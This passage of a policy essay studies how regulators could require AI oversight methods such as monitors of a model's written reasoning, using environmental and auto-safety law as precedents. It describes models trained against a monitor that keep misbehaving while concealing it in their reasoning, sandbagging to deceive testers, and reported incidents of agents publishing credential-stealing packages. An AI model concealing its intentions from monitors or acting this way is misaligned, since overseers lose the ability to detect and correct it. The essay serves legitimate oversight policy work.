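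An invented example shows how the number of flags can mislead. A model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 tasks and admits it in its reasoning in 90 of them, all of which the monitor flags. After training against the monitor, the model misbehaves in 60 tasks and admits it in six. Flags have fallen by 93% and misbehaviour by 40%, but the cases that nobody sees, and that staff therefore cannot stop, have risen from 10 to 54.

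A test with planted problems could also miss this. If the testers use recorded cases, the reasoning in them comes from an older model or from the testers themselves, so the monitor could still catch 95% of those cases even if the new model wrote almost no reasoning for it to read.

The Frontier Model Forum advises against training models to make their reasoning look better, and OpenAI tries to keep its graders from seeing the reasoning, although they have sometimes seen it by accident. Hiding the reasoning from customers also removes a reason for such training, because a company that displayed it would be tempted to train away embarrassing thoughts. A law requiring developers to show customers the full reasoning might therefore make it less useful to monitors.

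These precautions are voluntary, and the accidents show that they can fail. They also don't stop a developer from comparing several versions of a model and releasing the one with the fewest flags. A developer that does this often enough may be selecting for models that reveal less, even if it never trains on the monitor's verdicts.

### Testing first and withdrawing later

A cheap laboratory test of how MTBE spreads and breaks down in wet soil would have shown cause for concern in 1979. The panel recommended assessing the effects of every major new additive on air, soil and water before anyone sells it. McGarity would also make the manufacturer prove that the additive is safe. He concedes that there is always one more study to do, so a regulator has to decide when further testing is no longer worthwhile. Testing would not have been enough without a duty to act on the results. By 1986 the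 EPA knew about the leaks and still settled for tests that mostly ignored drinking water.

The airbag rule lacked a crash test with a small, badly positioned dummy. Requiring dummies of several sizes in 1972 might have delayed the rule further, since a court had just sent it back because one dummy was unfinished. A simpler check would have been to fire the bag in a parked car with a child-sized dummy leaning against it.

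The power to withdraw a requirement mattered at least as much as the testing. NHTSA could rewrite its own standard, and it let carmakers reduce the force of their airbags within months of formally acknowledging in 1996 that airbags could kill children. The EPA could not do the same with the oxygen requirement, because Congress had written it into the statute and allowed waivers only on air-quality grounds. But the same freedom to rewrite the standard had also let successive Secretaries of Transportation postpone the airbag, so making a rule hard to delay can also make it hard to correct.

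If an AI oversight statute set a fixed deadline, as Congress did for car exhaust, it would need a separate clause letting the regulator change the required method at any time if evidence shows the method causes harm elsewhere. Developers would have an incentive to exaggerate such evidence, as Claybrook accused carmakers of doing, so a change of method should not reduce the total oversight a developer must carry out.

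Before requiring a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, the regulator would need a baseline for how often that reasoning reveals misbehaviour. Testers could give a model tempting opportunities to misbehave, use the record of its actions to identify every case where it did, and calculate the share of those cases in which its written reasoning revealed the misbehaviour. In the invented example, that share is 90% before the training and 10% after it. Repeating the measurement for each new model would show whether the requirement was having this side effect, at least for misbehaviour that leaves a trace in the actions.

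This measurement matters more for AI than its equivalent did for petrol or cars. People could taste MTBE, and investigators could examine a crash, but reasoning that leaves out a model's intentions looks the same as the reasoning of a model that has none. Correction could be quicker, though, because a developer can take a model out of service in a day if it has a replacement, whereas old airbags stayed on the road for years after 1997 and MTBE stayed in the ground. The regulator could also correct the fault without abandoning monitoring, just as NHTSA kept airbags but let carmakers weaken them. It could keep the duty to read the reasoning but forbid developers to train on what the monitor finds.

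## Defining the best available method from the practice of leading firms

A regulator with the power to replace a required oversight method also needs a way to choose the replacement. The law can require the "best available method", but legislators have given that phrase and similar ones very different meanings. Depending on the wording, the benchmark can be the average existing firm, the best existing firm, or a pilot plant that has not yet operated commercially. No carmaker was selling cars with catalytic converters in 1970, so a rule based on the average car, or even the cleanest car on sale, would not have led carmakers to adopt them.

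### What the law takes as its benchmark

The Clean Water Act of 1972 set three benchmarks, which a federal appeals court described in *CPC International Inc. v. Train* (8th Cir. 1975). Existing factories had until 1977 to match the "best practicable" technology, and the EPA had to weigh the technology's total cost against the pollution it would prevent. They had until 1983 to match the "best available technology economically achievable". The EPA still had to consider cost for this benchmark, but no longer had to compare it with the benefits. New factories had to match the "best available demonstrated" technology from the start, since their designers could still choose among many processes. For each benchmark, the EPA set a discharge limit based on the technology and let factories meet it by any means.

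Congress meant "demonstrated" to include technology that was not yet in common use. A House committee wrote that one operating plant or good data from a pilot plant would be enough. A Senate committee added that the technology did not have to be in routine use, provided that firms could get it at a reasonable cost and in a reasonable time.

The Clean Air Act's "adequately demonstrated" test for new factories and power stations, which the EPA used for its sulphur dioxide limits, also takes cost into account. The D.C. Circuit, in a passage that the Eighth Circuit quotes, let the agency project from existing technology but ruled out "crystal ball" forecasts. It also gave the EPA less room for prediction if a limit applied immediately than if companies had a year or two to prepare. The technology can be demonstrated abroad. In 2015 the EPA based a limit for new coal-fired power stations on capturing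 part of their carbon dioxide, and its main working example was a single plant in Canada.

In areas where the air is too dirty, a large new plant must reach the "lowest achievable emission rate". This is either the strictest limit in any state's plan for that type of plant or the strictest that any such plant has achieved in practice, whichever is tighter. A state's limit does not apply if the owner shows that nobody can meet it. One plant can therefore set the standard for the whole country, and regulators give cost little weight.

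In 1990, Congress told the EPA to base its minimum standard for toxic air pollutants, called the floor, on the performance of existing plants. The floor is the average performance of the best 12% of plants, or of the best five if the industry has fewer than 30. The EPA cannot consider cost when it calculates the floor, but it can when it decides whether to set a stricter standard. New plants must match the best similar plant.

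The European Union's law on industrial emissions defines "available" techniques as those developed on a scale that allows an industry to use them under economically and technically viable conditions. A technique counts even if nobody in the country concerned uses it, as long as operators can reasonably get it. Officials, companies and campaign groups exchange data on each industry and agree on a reference document. Regulators use its conclusions when they set limits in permits. The law treats "emerging" techniques separately, and regulators do not base those limits on them.

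Japan's Top Runner programme sets energy efficiency targets for products such as cars and air conditioners. Regulators base each target on the most efficient product on sale and the progress they expect, and they give companies several years to meet it. Each company has to meet the target on average across its sales, so it can keep selling some less efficient models.

| Formula | Benchmark | Cost | Pilot plants | Foreign practice |
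|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Adequately demonstrated" system (new plants) | Best system that someone has shown to work | Weighed | Can support a forecast | EPA has relied on it |
| Best available technology (Clean Water Act) | Best technology, even at a single plant | Weighed, but not against benefits | Can be enough, with good data | Not mentioned |
| Lowest achievable emission rate | Strictest limit in a state plan or in practice | Hardly counts | Not enough | Not mentioned |
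| Toxic-air floor | Average of the best 12%, or of the best five | Left out of the floor | Not enough | Only plants that the rule covers |
| EU best available techniques | Most effective techniques ready for industrial use | Weighed against advantages | Not enough | Counts if operators can get the technique |
| Top Runner | Most efficient product on sale, plus expected progress | Regulators can leave out unusually expensive products | Not enough | Imports on sale in Japan count |

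The lowest achievable emission rate is one of the strictest formulas and nearly ignores cost, but it can only require what some plant already achieves or some state already requires. The rules for new plants can require a technology that no firm in the industry has adopted, although they weigh cost. For a regulator interested in immature methods, how a formula treats pilot plants therefore matters more than how it treats cost.

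### Carrying a method from one firm to another

The Eighth Circuit case shows how much evidence a regulator needs to require an unproven method. Companies that turn corn into starch and syrup challenged the EPA's limits for new plants. The agency had based those limits on a treatment process in which bacteria would digest most of the waste and a deep filter bed would then catch much of what remained.

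The court accepted the EPA's forecast for the first step, although no plant was using all of the best controls together. The agency had data on what each control achieved in existing plants and had explained why a new plant could combine them. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator could require a combination that no developer yet uses, such as OpenAI's internal detectors with a rival's better review process, if it had results for both.

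The court rejected the forecast for the filters. They had worked in other industries and in town sewage works, and the court agreed that a standard could rest on technology borrowed from elsewhere. But the EPA had to show three things:

1. the technology was available outside the industry;
2. it would transfer to the industry;
3. it could reasonably be expected to achieve the required reduction there.

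It was doubtful that filters used in municipal sewage treatment would work on waste from corn plants. Water reaching the filters in municipal plants normally carried less than 30 milligrams of solids per litre. The EPA's own figures for treated corn-plant waste were 50 to 200, and sudden surges were common. The agency said filtration "should significantly reduce" the waste but gave no test results. The court gave it 120 days to find support for the limits or write new ones.

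An AI monitor could fail to transfer for similar reasons. OpenAI's system reads the model's reasoning and its internal activity, so it might work much less well on a rival's model that writes down little of its reasoning. A regulator could meet the court's conditions by running the monitor on the other developer's records before writing the requirement, measuring its performance there instead of predicting it.

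The court also sent back a rule against discharges that were "excessive over relatively short time periods" because a company could not tell in advance which discharges would violate it. The Sixth Circuit had raised a similar objection to the crash-test dummy three years earlier.

### Two meanings of "state of the art" in European AI law

European rules on AI refer to the "state of the art" rather than the best available technique, and the phrase has two meanings. One comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which asks Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk AI systems on ten subjects, including human oversight. A company that follows the resulting standards is legally presumed to meet the parts of the AI Act they cover.

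The request keeps the Commission's earlier definition, which covers accepted good practice and need not extend to experimental research. A standards committee could therefore include an experimental method, but a company could object that the law did not require one.

The definition leaves little to require where there is no accepted method. The newsletter adamleonsmith notes that the EU wants standards in areas where "there is no existing state of the art". *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* counts knowledge of the sources of risk as state of the art, but not all of the remedies. Under the Commission's definition, a developer might therefore have to know that its model could hide its reasoning, but not have to use any particular method to check.

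The other meaning, which applies to the companies that train the most capable models, comes from the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted the code, and developers can choose to sign it. Signatories accept that managing the largest risks will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. They also accept that the chapter should encourage them to advance the state of the art.

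Several of the code's provisions make sense only if "state of the art" covers more than accepted good practice. Developers must test their models with at least state-of-the-art techniques for reducing the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming. No technique for this has the settled acceptance described in the standardisation request. The code also lists loss of control over a model among the risks that every signatory must assess, although research on preventing it is still at an early stage.

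Signatories must also keep their safety frameworks state of the art. Once a model is on the market, they must reassess the frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for instance, a safeguard becomes materially less effective. The fall in monitorability between OpenAI's Sol and Astra looks like such a case. A definition based on accepted good practice would not have required OpenAI to respond, because no other developer was doing better in a way the industry had accepted.

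The choice of definition decides which oversight methods a regulator could require. A leading developer monitors its agents' actions, so that method would qualify under the code and might soon qualify as accepted good practice. Monitoring written reasoning would also qualify under the code, but its acceptance is less secure because the industry calls the method fragile. A regulator could require weak-to-strong training only under something like the pilot-plant rule, with results from realistic models, and debate would need far better results than it has. If legislators adopted the standardisation request's definition for frontier developers, the law could spread monitoring but do almost nothing for the other methods.

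The code's wider definition is less certain, because a developer can check whether a technique appears in a published standard but can only argue about where the forefront of research lies. The code is also voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations elsewhere. If regulators come to treat the chapter as a list of what is normal, developers could face less pressure to go further.

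### Five developers and two benchmarks

An invented example shows how much depends on the arithmetic. Five developers monitor 99%, 90%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their agents' activity. There are fewer than 30 of them, so the toxic-air formula would take the average of the best five, which is everyone:

$$\frac{99 + 90 + 60 + 40 + 20}{5} = 61.8$$

This formula identifies the leaders in a large industry, but with only five firms it gives the industry average. A rule based on the single best firm, like the one for new plants that emit toxic pollutants, gives 99%.

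| Share monitored now | Increase needed to reach 61.8% | Increase needed to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | None |
| 90% | None | 9 points |
| 60% | 1.8 points | 39 points |
| 40% | 21.8 points | 59 points |
| 20% | 41.8 points | 79 points |

If monitoring adds 20% to the computing behind the work it covers, as OpenAI estimates, the developer that monitors 20% of its agents' work now spends an extra 4% on their computing. A rule based on the average would raise that to about 12%, and one based on the best firm would raise it to about 20%. Both are large increases for a company that has built almost no monitoring, and the best-firm rule might be impossible to meet quickly. The companies that are behind would then argue together for a postponement, as the carmakers did.

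The average rule can become stricter without being amended. If the two leaders keep monitoring as much as before and the other three rise to the required 61.8%, the new average is 74.9%. A regulator that recalculated after each round would next get 82.7%, then 87.4%, then 90.3%. The standard would gradually approach the leader's 99%, and each step would be easier for the firms that are behind than one large jump.

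But the leading developers might cut back to 61.8% to save money. All five developers would then comply, and the average would be the same as before the rule, so the standard would not change no matter how often the regulator recalculated it. The rule would only have shifted monitoring from careful developers to careless ones.

The simple average also treats every developer as equally large. If the one monitoring 20% runs half of all agent activity and each of the others runs an eighth, then developers monitor only 46% of the industry's activity, and raising that one firm's share would do more than any other change a rule could make. A regulator could weight the average by activity, but a large firm that monitors little would then lower the standard it has to meet. It would be safer to base the standard on the leading firms and use the weights only to decide which firms to inspect first.

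Congress softened the toxic-air rules by applying the average to existing plants and the best-plant benchmark to new ones. That compromise has a lasting effect in heavy industry, where a plant may run for decades. Leading AI models last only months, so a law that required 61.8% for existing models and 99% for new ones would soon amount to a 99% rule for nearly all the models that matter. Lagging companies would have a transition period while their old models remained in use, so the law would not need a suspension clause.

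### What the leader gains and loses

Under either rule, a developer's performance helps set its rivals' obligations. With the average, an extra point of monitoring by any of the five developers raises the standard by a fifth of a point. With the best-firm benchmark, an extra point from the leader raises the standard by a full point, while one from any other developer has no effect.

If the leader has already paid for monitoring, it may keep improving and disclose what it can do, even though the ratchet effect suggests that it will stop improving or hide its abilities. At 99% coverage, its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as its agents do, while the weakest rival's uses 4%. The average rule cuts that 16-point gap to about 7 points, and the best-firm rule closes it. The leader then has a good reason to publish its figures. GM defended the exhaust rule in 1973 for much the same reason.

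A leader has more reason to hold back in three situations. It may not have paid for a method yet, and demonstrating it in the laboratory would commit the firm to an expense it could otherwise avoid. Its rivals may be able to copy the method more cheaply than it could develop it. Or it may doubt that it can keep monitoring 99% of activity. If the law made the figure from a good month a permanent minimum, a developer that monitored nearly everything that month would be in breach after a software failure. The EPA's limits for corn plants allowed for such variation by letting a plant discharge up to three times the permitted monthly average on a single day. A monitoring rule could likewise set a monthly average and a lower daily minimum.

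Congress anticipated part of the problem in the toxic-air law. When the EPA averages the best 12% of plants, it has to leave out those that only recently reached the lowest achievable emission rate, so a plant that has just made a large improvement does not immediately raise the floor for everyone. An AI law could give a developer a similar interval, perhaps six months, before a new method counted towards the benchmark, but by then some of the models the method was meant for would be out of date.

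A regulator could instead set the standard at the level of the second-best firm, which is 90% in the example. The leader could then disclose 99% without raising its own obligation, and would have nine points of slack in which to experiment. The second-best firm would already meet the standard. A new method would become compulsory only after a second developer had adopted it, which would also be some evidence that it transfers between companies. However, two developers could hold the whole industry back by agreeing to stay below what is possible, so the rule would need a ban on such agreements, like the one in the carmakers' settlement.

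The European Commission's code offers leading developers recognition instead of protection. If a developer achieves equal or better safety more efficiently by other means, the code considers this an advance in the state of the art and worth considering for wider adoption. This suits a developer that has found a cheaper monitor, since a regulator that adopts it lowers everyone's costs, but it does less for one whose monitor is better but more expensive.

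### What published frameworks reveal

Regulators could try to build the benchmark from the safety frameworks that developers publish, which describe the risks they test for and how they will respond. The 2025 frameworks differed in what they covered as well as in how strict they were. Google DeepMind's framework described automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as an early safeguard against a model that deceives its developers. Meta's framework focused on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. In its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

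Nobody can average these documents, because one developer's threshold for dangerous capability and another's promise to read its model's reasoning are not amounts of the same thing. A regulator could still list safeguards and count how many developers promise each one. The count would show which methods the industry accepts, but not how well developers carry them out.

Frameworks also become less informative when they have legal force. LawAI, the legal research institute that published *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, has studied this effect. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish frameworks. A developer cannot ignore a commitment in its framework without changing the document, but the law sets no minimum for what the framework must contain. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise promising little, and would do so more firmly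 if the regulator also used the promises to calculate everyone's obligations.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that the regulator use developers' published commitments as one source among several, along with government analysis, independent research and its own examiners' findings. The regulator would then rely on its own judgment "rather than averaging industry custom". The minimum requirement would take into account what developers have already proved feasible, but could go beyond it.

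### Too few firms to compare

With only a handful of firms, any benchmark based on their practice is fragile. The European Commission says that the code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies. ARI would cover developers that have trained a model with at least $10^{26}$ calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. If one of five firms leaves the market or merges, the average can jump. In the example, losing the developer at 20% would raise the average from 61.8% to 72.3%, even though no firm had increased its monitoring. A leader may also be unusual for reasons unrelated to effort, such as running fewer agents.

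The regulator could reduce this dependence by running its own trials. It could pay an independent supplier to build a monitor, run it on records from two or three developers and publish the overall results. Such a trial could demonstrate the method even if no developer had adopted it, much as a pilot plant could support a water pollution limit. The European code suggests that 20 working days is enough for most model evaluations, so a trial on existing records need not take years. Testing the monitor on live work would take longer.

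A trial can also make a method look more practical than it is. A supplier running a monitor on a small sample can investigate every alarm thoroughly, which no developer could do with a million actions a day. The trial would have to report the computing and staff time used so that the regulator could judge the cost at full scale. The Eighth Circuit criticised the EPA for a similar failure on costs, because the agency had estimated the cost for new plants from figures for converting old ones and had used 1971 prices in a 1974 document.

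### Practice that nobody outside can see

A benchmark based on leading practice fails if the regulator does not know what that practice is. Much of the riskiest activity happens inside companies, with models that no customer has used. According to LawAI, the main model in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. The EU's duty to report serious incidents may apply only to models on the European market, and its definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI products. OpenAI reported the break-in but not an episode in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

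California's law has a different gap. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but they choose which assessments to conduct. A developer can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing less, and a benchmark calculated from the summaries would reward the companies that knew least about their own risks.

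Disclosure duties are the obvious remedy, and the useful ones require facts that a developer cannot make vaguer. Signatories of the European code must give the Commission's AI Office their complete, unredacted frameworks within five business days of confirming them. ARI would add confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has taken over a developer's own research and how people oversee it, with important changes reported within four business days. LawAI wants California to be able to demand records and examine the systems involved, and to require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that companies don't benefit from failing to look for them.

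For a monitoring benchmark, the regulator would need to know how much agent activity each developer had, how much of it a monitor covered, and what share of planted problems the monitor caught. Examiners could check the coverage figure against the developer's logs. The toxic-air law is a useful precedent because, for small industries, it lets the EPA use any data it "could reasonably obtain", not only what companies volunteer.

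As with trial results, the regulator would do better to keep each company's figures confidential and publish only the resulting standard. If the standard is an average of five firms' figures, secrecy is limited, because anyone who knew four of them could work out the fifth. Setting the standard at the second-best figure reveals less, because it exposes one figure without naming the firm.

### When every firm weakens at once

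Any benchmark based only on current practice falls when practice gets worse. If all five developers cut their monitoring by a third, the leader drops to 66% and the average to 41.2%. A regulator that recalculated the benchmark would set a weaker standard, and each company would be in the same position relative to it as before, without anyone having broken a rule.

Leading companies could all weaken their safeguards without any agreement to do so. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements in response to a rival, and Anthropic's 2026 policy made a pause depend on its lead over competitors. If several companies follow similar policies, then when one weakens its safeguards, the others can have grounds to do the same. A regulatory benchmark based on their practice would then fall too, removing the last obstacle to weaker safeguards.

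ARI's answer is to let each review raise the minimum but never lower the margin of safety that the previous review set. Since 1987, American water law has had a similar rule that generally prevents a factory's new permit from being weaker than its old one. In the example, the 61.8% minimum would remain in force after the developers cut back, and every developer except the leader would be in breach.

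It is hard to decide which measure of protection must not fall. When OpenAI moved from Sol to Astra, it would still have met a floor on the share of activity monitored, because it monitors all of Astra's work with tools, even though the monitor had less to read. ARI separates the technical requirement, which the regulator may relax as methods improve, from the public's margin of safety, which it may not reduce. That distinction is right, but it needs a measure of protection that works across different models, such as the catch rate on planted problems, and that measure is less settled than coverage. Until it exists, a regulator could hold coverage steady and require a new trial whenever a new model proves harder to monitor.

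A standard that can never be lowered may also make regulators timid. Officials who can't correct a mistake by lowering the standard the next year will leave a margin for error when they set it, and developers will press for a large one. ARI's scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, but nine years is much too long to wait to correct an unworkable monitoring target. To reduce this problem, the regulator could set a demanding provisional standard based on the best or second-best firm, collect a year of results, and only then make permanent the level that developers had sustained.
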